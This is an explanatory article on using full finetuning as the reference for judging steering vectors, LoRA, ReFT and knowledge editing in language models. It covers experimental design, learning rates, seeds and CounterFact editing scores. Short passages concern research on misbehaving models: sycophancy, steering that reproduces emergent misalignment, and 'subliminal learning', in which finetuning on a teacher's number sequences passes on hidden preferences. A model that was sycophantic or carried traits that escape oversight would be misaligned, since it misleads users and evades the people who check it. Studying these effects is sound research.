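# Full finetuning as a reference point for judging localized behavioural interventions in language models

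## What is compared, and why finetuning serves as the yardstick

Researchers can change how a trained language model behaves without retraining all of it, for example by adding a fixed vector to its internal computation, rewriting a few of its weights, or altering how it picks each word. The size of the resulting change in behaviour is hard to judge from the changed model alone, so researchers often finetune the whole model for the same behaviour and see how close the lighter method comes. The fully finetuned model, or its score, is then the *reference*. Work on AI safety often needs this comparison because many lighter methods aim at faults such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Halving sycophancy with a vector is a weaker result if full finetuning would have eliminated sycophancy altogether.

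### Inside the model

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, usually billions of them, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes with those weights for a particular prompt.

The computation runs through a stack of *layers*. Llama-2-7B, a Meta model of 2023 on which much of the early steering work was done, has 32. Each token enters the stack as a vector of several thousand numbers, and each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back. The running sum is the *residual stream*. If $h$ is the vector that enters a layer, then (leaving out some rescaling) the vector that leaves it is

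$$h' = h + \text{Attn}(h) + \text{MLP}(h + \text{Attn}(h)).$$

Attention (Attn) brings in information from other tokens, while the multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream vector into next-token probabilities. A change to the residual stream at layer 15 reaches every later layer, which is why most steering is applied to the residual stream.

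### Ways to change behaviour

*Full finetuning* continues the training of a finished model on new material and can change every weight, but not the architecture. In supervised finetuning, the material is a set of example responses, and gradient descent raises the probability of their tokens in many small steps. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a scoring rule or a second model rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the ratings come from a model of human preferences. *From Weights to Activations*, an overview of adaptation methods by Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), credits full finetuning with reliable gains on the target task and lists forgetting and unintended drift among its drawbacks.

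*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) keeps the original weight matrices fixed and trains a small correction to some of them. For a matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and columns, the corrected matrix is $W + BA$, where $B$ has 4,096 rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and 4,096 columns. With $r = 8$, the correction has about 65,000 trainable numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in $W$.

A *steering vector* leaves the model's weights unchanged. During generation, a fixed vector $v$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, is added to the residual stream at a chosen layer, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$. The vector can be trained or computed. A *trained* vector comes from gradient descent. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) traces this kind to work from 2022 that optimized random vectors until the model produced a given sentence. A *computed* vector needs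 no optimization. It is the average difference between the model's activations on texts that show the behaviour and its activations on texts that do not. An early example subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love".

*Representation finetuning* (ReFT) also changes activations and keeps the weights fixed, but it trains a small function of the activation instead of a constant, so different tokens can receive different shifts. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes both ReFT and LoRA as training low-rank matrices, which adapt activations in ReFT and weights in LoRA.

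*Knowledge editing* changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about a particular fact, such as who heads a company. Many editing methods update only one or a few MLP matrices.

Steering, ReFT and most knowledge editing are *localized interventions*, changes confined to a few layers, weights or directions in activation space. Two other families leave the model's internals unchanged: *prompting*, which changes only the input text, and *decoding-time methods*, which change only how each token is chosen from the model's output probabilities, for example by shifting them towards those of a small finetuned model.

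### What a score leaves open

Suppose a model contradicts a user's false claim in 40% of test conversations, and in 60% once a steering vector is added. If full finetuning for the same behaviour reaches 62%, the vector's share of the finetuning gain, called the *gap recovered*, is 20 of 22 percentage points, or about 91%. If finetuning reaches 95%, the gap recovered by the same vector is only 20 of 55 points, or about 36%.

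The lower end of the scale, the *floor*, needs to be defined as carefully as the upper end. It is the unmodified model's score under a stated prompt and decoding method, here 40%. If a one-line instruction to correct false claims raises that score to 55%, the vector's lead over the simplest alternative is five points.

Finetuning provides a reference score that the same model actually reached, whereas a perfect score may be out of reach for reasons unrelated to the intervention, such as ambiguous test items, a judge that makes mistakes, or a model too small for the task. But finetuning is expensive, which may partly explain why the comparison is less common than one would expect. Ostermann and colleagues found that work on steering mostly compares steering methods with one another or with prompting.

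### Ceiling, rival, target

Papers that do include a finetuned model use it for different purposes, often without saying which.

Some studies treat full finetuning as a *ceiling*, the best the model could do on the task. A low score for the intervention then counts as a shortfall of the method, and a matching score means there was little left to gain. This use assumes that the finetuning was close to the best available, with enough data of the right kind, a sensible learning rate, and a stop before overfitting set in. A careless run sets the ceiling too low and makes the intervention look better than it is. Even a good run may not reach the true maximum. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of models that generate visual material rather than text, scores steering vectors as a share of the improvement from reinforcement learning. On one model,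 Wan2.1, the vectors achieved 111.9% of that improvement, so a lighter method found a better solution than the reinforcement-learning run did.

When finetuning is treated as a *rival*, it is one of the methods being compared, and an intervention that outperforms it is the better method. This assumes a fair comparison, in which both sides get comparable data and tuning effort, and the same tests cover what each method breaks as well as what it achieves. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods in this way, including prompting, LoRA and supervised finetuning, on two Gemma-2 models from Google. The task was to make responses express a given concept, and a judge model scored the results from 0 to 2. On English prompts with the smaller model, supervised finetuning raised the score by 1.17 points, LoRA by 1.08, and a steering method that learns how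 strongly to act on each token by 1.31.

Finetuning came in slightly behind in that table, so it did not act as a ceiling there. Even the small deficit is uncertain, because Yang and colleagues saved computation by training finetuned models for only 20 concepts, 13 of which entered this comparison, against 50 for the other methods. The study's main result is that no steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than a well-written prompt without also doing more damage elsewhere.

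As a *target*, the finetuned model supplies more than a score. The aim is to reproduce what finetuning changed inside the model, and the starting point is a piece of algebra. If finetuning turns a weight matrix $W$ into $W + \Delta W$, the output for an input $h$ becomes

$$(W + \Delta W)h = Wh + \Delta W h.$$

For that one matrix, the weight change has the same effect as adding the vector $\Delta W h$ to the output. This vector depends on $h$, so a steering vector, which is constant, can reproduce only the part of the shift that is common to all tokens. Reproducing the rest requires a function of the activation, as in ReFT.

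Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, carry this reasoning through a whole layer, and they call finetuning the "gold standard target behavior". Their theoretical tool is what they term an oracle, the activation of the finetuned model minus that of the original model at the same point:

$$\delta h_{\text{oracle}} = h_{\text{FT}} - h_{\text{base}}.$$

Adding the difference between the finetuned and base models' activations to the base model would reproduce the finetuned activations. This oracle intervention is impractical because computing it requires the finetuned model, but it helps to decide where an intervention should go. In the model that Adila and colleagues measured, the MLP accounted for only 40–70% of the size of a layer's output. A shift that copies only the MLP's part therefore misses much of what finetuning can alter, so they place their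 interventions after the whole layer. On average, their trained interventions came within 0.2–0.9% of the accuracy of full finetuning, with 0.04% as many trainable parameters. Two models can have similar accuracy but compute their answers differently, so claims about how an intervention changes a model's internals require direct evidence from those internals.

The same subtraction also yields ordinary steering vectors. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) averages the difference between finetuned and original activations on the same prompts and adds the result back during generation. In this case, finetuning on a narrow task produces misbehaviour well outside that task, and the vector is meant to reproduce that misbehaviour. Using a finetuned model as the target assumes that its changes are worth copying, but copying its internal changes also copies the unwanted ones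 unless something separates them out.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, use the finetuned model as a yardstick to find out what training taught. They took nine base models, each paired with a "thinking" model trained from it to reason at length before answering, and tried to reproduce the difference with a handful of steering vectors, each tied to one kind of reasoning step. They say in advance that high recovery means the vectors capture what training changed, while low recovery means the finetuned model learned something the vectors cannot represent. The vectors recovered about 76% of the gap on mathematics problems for models trained by reinforcement learning, but only about 11% for models trained by imitating the output of a stronger reasoner.

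So the size of the gap depends on which kind of finetuning supplied the reference. The higher figure, 76%, measures the vectors together with the finetuned model's timing, because the rebuilt model uses the thinking model as it writes, both to detect where the two would choose different tokens and to select the vector. Venhoff and colleagues intend this, since they claim that reinforcement learning mainly teaches timing, but it would be a mistake to quote the figure as the strength of steering alone.

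### Two early comparisons

In the summer of 2023, the question of what counts as the reference came up on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers use. Nina Rimsky's *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering* (2023) described adding a computed sycophancy vector to Llama-2-7b-chat, a chat model Meta had already finetuned with human feedback. Alex Turner, who had worked on some of the first computed vectors, commented that the post seemed to show substantial reductions in sycophancy, "beyond whatever was achieved with Meta's finetuning". Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, asked how anyone could know that finetuning could not achieve this. He guessed that Meta had not bothered to train against obvious sycophancy, and that doing so would remove it. Turner replied that he had meant an improvement on whatever Meta did, not that Meta could not have done comparably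 well by trying.

Greenblatt and Rimsky could both be right, because they had different models in mind. Llama-2-7b-chat had been finetuned, but for general use as an assistant, so its unsteered score is the baseline in a comparison about sycophancy. Greenblatt was asking about a model finetuned specifically to change sycophancy, which did not yet exist. Most of the results initially lacked the unsteered baseline too, as a commenter pointed out. When Rimsky added it, the results showed that subtracting the vector had a much smaller effect than adding it.

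Turner also held the broader view that steering would add something on top of finetuning even where it did not outperform it. He later proposed a test to compare how much each method changes behaviour when both use the same pairs of sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers. The steering vector is computed from these pairs and added at layer 15. Finetuning trains only layer 15, raising the probability of, for example, the sycophantic answer in each pair.

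The design compares steering and finetuning using the same data and the same layer, unlike a loose comparison with an existing chat model. Because only that layer is trained, the test cannot show what full finetuning would achieve. Training could in principle reproduce the steering vector by adjusting a constant term in the layer, so if steering performs better, it is because training failed to find a solution that the layer could express.

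In the discussion under Rimsky's post, Greenblatt also objected that Turner and his colleagues finetuned on multiple-choice answers but evaluated free-form ones. He called this a rather unnatural way to finetune and expected more natural approaches to work better. The experiment showed little about the original question of which method reduces sycophancy more, because both brought the rate close to zero.

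A year later, Lucchetti and Guha (2024) explicitly referred to a ceiling in a study of models that write code. *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* examines type prediction, in which a model fills in a missing annotation, such as one stating that a variable holds a whole number. Lucchetti and Guha took Python and TypeScript programs for which the model StarCoderBase predicted the right type, then made edits that do not affect what the program does, such as renaming a variable, until the prediction was wrong. They computed steering vectors from pairs of original and edited programs, added them at five neighbouring layers, and tested them on programs not used to compute them.

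Steering corrected 90% of the one-billion-parameter model's wrong predictions on Python programs with renamed types. To judge whether that was good, Lucchetti and Guha finetuned the model on the same dataset, reasoning that finetuning for a narrow task gives "an upper bound on how good the model can be at that task". The finetuned model reached the steered model's accuracy within the first of five passes through the data, and they concluded that the two methods were about equally effective.

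The lower bound in this experiment is zero by construction because the test set contains only prompts that the model gets wrong. The 90% is slightly inflated, since a random vector corrected 10%, which suggests that almost any disturbance would fix some of the errors. The upper bound rests on one training recipe with a single reported learning rate. The comparison also covers only the kind of edit on which steering did best. With renamed variables, the steering vector corrected 24% of the Python predictions, against 17% for a random one. Lucchetti and Guha report no finetuned score for that case, so it is unclear whether steering fell short or finetuning would have done little better.

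## Training the finetuned reference

A finetuned model's score depends on the objective, data, learning rate, training length, random seed and validation set that the experimenter chose. Choosing any of these carelessly usually makes the reference score too low, which makes the intervention look better than it should.

### Why the finetuned score is a lower estimate

Let $S(\theta)$ be the score of a model with weights $\theta$. Full finetuning may choose any weights at all, a set we can call $F$. A restricted method such as LoRA can reach only some of them, a subset $R$. Every member of $R$ is also in $F$, so

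$$\max_{\theta \in F} S(\theta) \;\ge\; \max_{\theta \in R} S(\theta).$$

This inequality is about the best weights that exist. Training returns particular weights $\hat\theta_F$, and $S(\hat\theta_F)$ is guaranteed only to be no higher than the maximum over $F$. Gradient descent follows the training loss instead of $S$, starts from the pretrained weights and stops after a limited number of steps. The fully finetuned model can therefore score below a restricted one. For example, if a LoRA model scores 64% and a fully finetuned model scores 58%, then $F$ contains weights that score 64%, but full finetuning did not find them.

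The argument covers only changes that some setting of the weights can reproduce. Adding a steering vector is equivalent to changing a layer's bias term, but Llama models, among others, have no bias terms. Adila and colleagues show that a trained function of the whole residual stream can do things at a single layer that a change to the MLP's weights cannot. Full finetuning is still a strong reference for these interventions, but it is not strictly an upper bound.

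Small datasets also favour restricted methods. Billions of free weights can fit a few hundred examples in many ways, most of which also fit accidents of the examples, such as a recurring phrase. A method with a few thousand trainable parameters is less able to fit such accidents. The accuracy figures of Adila and colleagues loosely fit this account. LoRA outscored full finetuning on three of four models when trained on their smallest set, about 1,100 science questions, but scored lower on three of four when trained on 97,000 mathematics questions. This is only weak evidence, because the two tasks differ in more than dataset size.

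### Six choices and how they go wrong

The first choice is the objective, which determines what training pushes the model towards. Supervised finetuning raises the probability of every token in the example responses, so the model learns their length, tone and layout along with the behaviour. If only a few tokens in each response carry the behaviour, they make up a small part of the loss, which can fall steadily while the behaviour hardly changes. Reinforcement learning optimizes the score directly, but it needs some initial successes. If the model never earns a reward, the reference is just the unmodified model. The model can also learn to produce responses that the rater scores highly but a second judge finds no better than before.

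The data should resemble the test in content and format. Experiments on *subliminal learning* show how much format can matter. A teacher model, told to love an animal, writes thousands of number sequences. A student, another copy of the same model, is finetuned on the numbers and often picks up the preference, although the numbers never mention the animal. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students of a wolf-loving teacher with a system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) that introduced the model as ChatGPT. With rank-8 LoRA, these students mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under the same prompt, 13.0% under an empty one, and 0.9% under the default prompt of Qwen, the model they were built on. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. Anyone who tested only with the default prompt would have concluded that finetuning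 had failed. Ordinary behaviours are probably less fragile, but a reference that scores well on its training prompts and poorly on the test prompts usually has a data problem. If training on half the examples lowers the score noticeably, the full set is probably still too small, and more examples would probably raise the score.

The learning rate sets the size of each training step. If it is too low, the loss is still falling when training ends, and if it is too high, the loss fluctuates or the model's text degenerates. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) shows that fixing the rate in advance can distort a comparison between methods. An encoder, a model that reads text without generating any, was trained to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. With fixed learning rates and 15 seeds per method, full finetuning scored 84.63% and LoRA 82.57%, a difference of 2.06 points (90% interval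 1.17 to 2.95). In a later search, each method's best rate was a quarter of its fixed one. Using the fixed rate had lowered full finetuning's score by 0.2 points and LoRA's by 3.4, more than the original difference between them.

Full finetuning was the more forgiving method in that case, but it may not be on another task. At a minimum, the search should cover several learning rates, and the best one should fall inside the range tested, because if it falls at the edge, a better rate may lie beyond it. When Adila and colleagues used their own method to train a single steering vector per layer on Gemma-3-1B, the selected rate was the highest of the five candidates on three of the four tasks for which they list it, so the vector might have performed better at a higher rate.

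How long to train depends on the behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that a student trained on data from a peacock-loving teacher showed no sign of the preference after two passes through the data, although steering the untrained model produced it readily. After ten passes, the student had the preference about as strongly as the steered model. Stopping the reference at two passes would therefore have made steering look far better than finetuning. However, Blank and colleagues also report that longer training made their results on this model less pronounced overall.

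A stopping rule works better than a fixed number of passes over the data. The usual rule is to save the model at intervals, test each saved copy on held-out prompts, and keep the best. The test should measure the behaviour as well as the loss. Blank and colleagues trained students with Adam and with plain gradient descent, adjusting the learning rates until both reached similar training losses, but only the Adam student preferred cats.

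The random seed, which determines the order of the examples among other things, can change the result by more than the gap under study. For the cat preference, Blank and colleagues give a mean of 67.7% over six seeds, with a 95% interval from 49.0% to 86.4%, so a single run could have given almost any value in the upper half of the scale. When a model writes the training examples, the result also depends on the seed used to generate them, which Nief and colleagues found mattered much more than the training seed. Several training runs on one generated dataset therefore understate the real spread.

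This selection needs a *validation set*, prompts used neither for training nor for the final test. Picking the learning rate or checkpoint with the best test score inflates the reference, because the highest score is partly due to chance. Suppose five models each have a true accuracy of 36% and the test has 254 questions. The standard error of each score is about 3 points, and if the errors are independent, the best of the five scores will be about 3.5 points too high on average. Selection on the test set is the main exception to the rule that a finetuned score is a lower estimate.

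### A comparison with 0.04% of the parameters

Adila and colleagues' accuracy comparison is among the most careful of its kind, but its results still depend heavily on the reference. They finetuned each of four models, with one to eight billion parameters, on six tasks: answering true-or-false questions about a passage (BoolQ), choosing which of two options fills a blank (Winogrande), answering science questions (ARC-Challenge), solving mathematics problems (GSM8K and AQuA), and evaluating nested list expressions (ListOps). Their intervention, an adapter, adds a trained low-rank function of the activation after every layer. They also tested ReFT, with the same number of trainable parameters as the adapter, and LoRA, with roughly ten times as many.

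Each method had five candidate learning rates, and validation data decided among them. Training lasted one pass, or three for GSM8K. The results for Llama-3.2-1B, in percent correct, were:

| Task | Full finetuning | Adapter | LoRA | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 88.2 | 86.2 | 84.7 | 84.1 |
| Winogrande | 58.2 | 60.1 | 57.0 | 49.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 60.3 | 60.3 | 61.6 | 57.0 |
| GSM8K | 32.2 | 31.5 | 31.8 | 31.6 |
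| AQuA | 36.2 | 36.5 | 33.6 | 30.2 |
| ListOps | 66.2 | 65.4 | 60.0 | 49.3 |

On average, the adapter is 0.2 points below full finetuning here, 0.7 below on Gemma-3-1B and 0.9 below on Qwen3-4B. The headline claim of a gap between 0.2 and 0.9 points comes from these averages.

The average difference of −0.2 is small partly because gains and losses cancel. The adapter is 2.0 points worse than finetuning on BoolQ and 1.9 better on Winogrande, and the mean absolute difference over the six tasks is 0.95 points. The signed average is useful for choosing a single method to use on every task, but it is a poor measure of how closely the adapter tracks finetuning on any particular one.

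Winogrande has the weakest reference. Guessing between its two options gives 50%, while full finetuning reached 58.2% on Llama-3.2-1B and only 51.4% on Gemma-3-1B. The test has about 1,770 items, which gives a standard error of 1.2 points, so the Gemma reference is barely distinguishable from guessing. All four methods scored between 49% and 52% on that model, but a reference that has learned almost nothing is easy to match. ReFT's five runs there had a standard deviation of zero, as one would expect if the model gave the same answer to every question.

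A later experiment in the same paper gives direct evidence that the reference on Llama-3.2-1B was too low. LoRA with rank 16 instead of 8 reached 64.3% on Winogrande, 6.1 points above full finetuning. By the inequality above, some setting of the full weights does at least as well. With 64.3% as the reference for this one task, the adapter goes from 1.9 points ahead to 4.2 points behind, and its average gap over the six tasks grows from 0.2 to about 1.2 points.

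Chance may have raised or lowered some of these scores. The main text describes them as means of five runs, but an appendix says that full finetuning was run only once. Rank-8 LoRA's scores on this task had a standard deviation of 4.8 points across runs. If full finetuning varied as much, a single run could easily have differed from its average by more than 2.0 points, the largest gap between full finetuning and the adapter in the table. The appendix also lists the selected learning rates for the adapter but not for full finetuning, so readers cannot check whether the search range was wide enough.

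The comparison also gives no score for the models before finetuning, so readers can't work out how much of the gap the intervention recovered. A difference of 2 points on BoolQ is minor if finetuning raised the score from 50% to 88%, but serious if the model started at 84%.

Much of the result still holds after these caveats. The adapter clearly outperformed ReFT at equal size, by 16 points on ListOps in the table above. On the larger models, where most references are well above chance, it stayed within about a point of full finetuning on most tasks. It is unclear whether it would stay this close to a reference trained over several seeds, and for longer where that helps. Rank-8 LoRA beat full finetuning in 12 of the 24 combinations of model and task, which suggests that the reference had room to improve.

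The instruction-tuning experiment has a similar weakness. It trained Llama-3.1-8B as a general assistant, with three passes over some 52,000 instructions and answers. A judge then compared the model's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Full finetuning won 11.49% of comparisons, the best adapter 11.34%, ReFT 10.96% and rank-8 LoRA 10.52%. Each figure has a standard error of about half a point, so the first three are statistically tied. LoRA at rank 16 won only 9.59%, although it can express everything that rank 8 can. That may be noise, or it may reflect poor tuning, because LoRA and full finetuning were each tuned over only two learning rates. Again, there is no score for the model before training.

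### LoRA as a stand-in

Full finetuning needs memory for every weight and for several more numbers that the optimizer keeps for each weight. LoRA avoids most of this memory use and needs only slightly more than two thirds as much computation per pass, so many researchers use a LoRA model as the reference. This is legitimate only if LoRA reaches the result that full finetuning would have reached.

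*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, is the most systematic comparison of LoRA with full finetuning. John Schulman and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models on two large supervised datasets with ranks from 1 to 512, searching for the best learning rate in every condition. High-rank LoRA and full finetuning followed nearly the same loss curve, while low ranks fell behind once the data exceeded what the adapter could store. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank 1 matched full finetuning. They attribute this to each attempt yielding only about one bit of information, namely whether the answer was right. In one experiment, 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supplied about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about three million trainable parameters.

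LoRA matches full finetuning only under certain conditions. It has to be applied to all layers, especially the MLPs. Adapters on attention alone did worse even with the same number of parameters. Large batches degrade LoRA's performance more than full finetuning's, whatever the rank. The best learning rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full finetuning, and perhaps fifteen times for runs of under a hundred steps. Thinking Machines' *lora primer*, the documentation for the company's training service, warns that people often keep their old rate when they switch to LoRA.

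A low-rank adapter should have enough capacity for most behavioural experiments. Schulman and his colleagues cite estimates of about two bits stored per parameter and about one bit of information per token of training text. A rank-8 adapter for an eight-billion-parameter model has some 20 million trainable parameters, so it could store the information in about 40 million tokens. A few thousand example conversations contain a small fraction of that number.

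The learning rate needs more care, because its best value can shift with the rank. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) includes a learning-rate search at each rank on mathematics data. With Adam, the selected rate fell from 0.001 at rank 2 to 0.00007 at rank 512, a factor of 14. Thinking Machines found a change of less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. The difference probably comes from how the two studies scaled the LoRA correction. Implementations multiply it by $c/r$, where $r$ is the rank and $c$ is a setting. Thinking Machines kept $c$ at 32, so the multiplier shrank as the rank grew, whereas the Muon study set $c$ to twice the rank, which kept the multiplier at 2. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) derives this dependence. Rank, multiplier, starting values and learning rate together determine the size of an update,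 so changing any of the first three can change the best learning rate.

Reports of a gap between LoRA and full finetuning should be read with this in mind. Tastan et al. say the LoRA variant they present in *LoFT* (2026) substantially narrows this gap. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) compares several variants, including LoFT, each at its own best learning rate. On commonsense questions with Gemma-3-1B, they all peaked at around 37%, though one needed learning rates more than ten times lower than standard LoRA. Some of the reported gains among variants may therefore come from better tuning. Full finetuning might still have done better than 37%, since the comparison covered only LoRA variants.

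For reinforcement learning, Adila and colleagues used LoRA in place of a full finetuning run. On GSM8K, a small reasoning model went from 10.2% to 81.5% with LoRA and to 84.7% with the adapter. If LoRA equals full finetuning in this setting, 81.5% should be close to the ceiling. The adapter's 3.2-point advantage means that the LoRA run fell short of its best, the equivalence does not extend to this model, or the adapter can do something that changing the weights cannot.

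Models trained with LoRA and with full finetuning can also differ when their scores are equal. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure. LoRA therefore can't stand in for full finetuning when the goal is to reproduce the finetuned model's internal changes. The difference in structure can also affect behaviour that the training data never called for.

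Subliminal learning is the clearest case. In June 2026 two groups reported that hidden traits pass from teacher to student under LoRA and much less, or not at all, under full finetuning. Blank and colleagues tried three models of seven to eight billion parameters, and full finetuning did not raise the preference for the target animal above the untrained model's in any of them. Nief and colleagues found the same, and also that the effect rises and then falls with LoRA rank. Under Qwen's default prompt, the preference rate for wolves was 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512, close to the untrained model's 8.9%. The decline at high rank is useful evidence because it is consistent with the full finetuning result but doesn't involve a change of method.

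The size of the difference is less certain. In a related experiment, Blank and colleagues steered the teacher with a vector instead of instructing it, and full finetuning did pass on the traits, though less strongly than rank-8 LoRA. But the LoRA students had ten passes through the data and the fully finetuned ones had three, so shorter training may explain some of the shortfall. The learning rates also differed by a factor of ten, but this is less of a concern because it is about the usual ratio between the two methods.

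Whether a LoRA model can replace a fully finetuned one as the reference depends on the behaviour. If the training examples display the behaviour openly, a well-tuned LoRA model is probably adequate. If the behaviour is a by-product of training on something else, LoRA may show an effect that full finetuning lacks. A steering vector could then recover most of the LoRA model's cat preference, but the fully finetuned model would show almost the same preference as the base model, so the percentage of that difference recovered would be meaningless.

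### A checklist for the reference

- The unmodified model has a score on the same test, and the reference is well above both that score and chance.
- Training examples and test prompts share a format, including the system prompt.
- The best learning rate lies inside the range searched, and the write-up names it.
- Held-out behaviour has levelled off or begun to decline, and the reference is the best saved copy.
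- There are at least three to five seeds, with the spread reported, and more if the spread is as large as the gap. Model-written data is generated afresh for some of them.
- Validation prompts made every selection, and the test set was used once.
- No restricted method beats the reference by more than the spread. If one does, the search continues, or the higher score becomes the reference.
- A LoRA stand-in covers all layers and has its own learning-rate search at the rank used, with at least one full finetuning run, on a smaller model if necessary, to check it.

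## Knowledge editing and its finetuning baseline

From 2022 on, knowledge editing papers reported large margins over finetuning, and researchers came to see finetuning as unsuited to the task. This conclusion relied on a weak finetuning baseline. When two later studies finetuned the models more carefully, most of the margin disappeared.

### One edited fact and three scores

An edit request names a subject, a relation and a new object. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine", although Curie was a physicist. Its dataset, CounterFact, contains 21,919 such records. The statements are deliberately false, because a model is unlikely to have learned them in pretraining.

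After the prompt "Pierre Curie's area of work is", the edited model should give "medicine" a higher probability than "physics". The share of edits for which it does is the *efficacy*. The *paraphrase score* applies the same test to reworded prompts, which in CounterFact usually begin with an unrelated sentence. The *neighbourhood score* uses prompts about other subjects with the same true answer, in this case other physicists, for whom "physics" should stay more probable than "medicine". The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

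$$S = \frac{3}{1/E + 1/P + 1/N}.$$

One low value pulls down the overall score. When Meng and colleagues finetuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, without limiting the weight change, the model scored 100 on efficacy, 96.6 on paraphrases and 10.3 on neighbours, which gives 25.5 overall. Even without an edit, GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, scores 22.2 on efficacy, 24.7 on paraphrases and 78.1 on neighbours, so a neighbourhood score near 78 means that an edit left nearby facts almost unchanged.

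Most papers also use zsRE, a set of factual questions. Here an edit succeeds only if the new answer is the model's most probable one, and the third score is accuracy on an unrelated question. Unmodified GPT-J answers only 27.0% of these correctly, so editing can't lower this score by much.

### How ROME and MEMIT change weights

Meng and colleagues looked for where to edit by adding noise to the subject's name and restoring the model's internal states one at a time. Restoring states in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, did most to recover the right answer, mainly through the MLPs. (Whether a successful edit there shows where the fact is stored is a separate question.) Their method, ROME, treats an MLP's second weight matrix $W$ as a memory in which a key vector $k_*$, encoding the subject, retrieves a value vector $Wk_*$, carrying information about the subject.

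ROME first averages the key over several short texts that end in the subject's name. It then uses gradient descent to find a value $v_*$ that makes the model produce the new object. Finally, it changes the matrix so that the key retrieves the new value:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ gives $\hat Wk_* = v_*$. The matrix $C$ holds statistics of the keys in Wikipedia text and limits how much the edit disturbs other memories.

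*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces MEMIT, which inserts thousands of facts at once. MEMIT replaces ROME's exact constraint with a least-squares fit over old and new memories, and spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J).

### The original baselines

The finetuning baselines were much simpler than the editing methods, and none of them was full finetuning. For ROME, Meng and colleagues trained a single MLP matrix in one layer, with a learning rate of 0.0005, until the loss on the new fact fell to 0.03. They chose layer 1 in GPT-2 XL and layer 21 in GPT-J after a search on 50 edits with at most 25 steps each. A second version, FT+L, kept every weight within a fixed distance of its original value. The MEMIT baseline also trained layer 21 of GPT-J, this time on all the edits for at most 25 steps, with weight decay instead of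 a hard limit on weight changes.

These are the published CounterFact scores:

| Setting | Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, one edit at a time | Finetuning, no limit | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| | Finetuning, with limit | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-J, 10,000 edits | Finetuning, weight decay | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 67.6 |
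| | ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 |
| | MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 |

Limiting the weight change during finetuning protected neighbouring facts, but the edits carried over less well to paraphrases. At 10,000 edits, even the simple finetuning baseline outperformed ROME, which inserts facts one after another. But finetuning also made the model's text much more repetitive, lowering a fluency score that penalizes repetition from 622 to 294. MEMIT kept the score at 620.

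The comparison was uneven, which is not apparent from the scores. ROME searches for its value vector on prompts with random text in front, which resemble CounterFact's paraphrase prompts, and it penalizes changes to what the model predicts after "Pierre Curie is a". The finetuned model was trained only on the bare prompt, and the only protection against side effects in any of the baselines was the restriction on weight changes.

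### Adding data

Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, gave finetuning comparable help. They trained GPT-J with LoRA on the 10,000 CounterFact edits. They first restricted the loss to the tokens of the new answer, then added 15 copies of each edit's prompt with random text in front, and then added 20 unedited facts per edit from the dataset's training split. This gave 360,000 training facts, none of them from the evaluation prompts.

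| Training | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Overall | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits only | 79.6 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 52.8 | 626 |
| + loss on the answer only | 97.1 | 62.1 | 34.7 | 54.3 | 564 |
| + prefixed prompts | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.0 | 63.7 | 551 |
| + unedited facts | 98.8 | 93.6 | 72.0 | 86.5 | 352 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 | 620 |

The unedited facts account for 22.8 of the 33.7 points gained. Training on them teaches the model to leave most facts unchanged, which nothing in the original baselines' training data did. A further run that trained only layers 3 to 5, without LoRA, reached 91.1. MEMIT also edits these layers, so finetuning probably benefited here from the editing methods' research into where facts are stored. Dropping LoRA may also have contributed, since on GPT-2 XL that change alone raised the score from 85.4 to 86.9.

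For single edits to GPT-2 XL, Gangadhar and Stratos used the 15 most similar facts instead of random ones. Finetuning then scored 83.1, still below ROME's 89.2.

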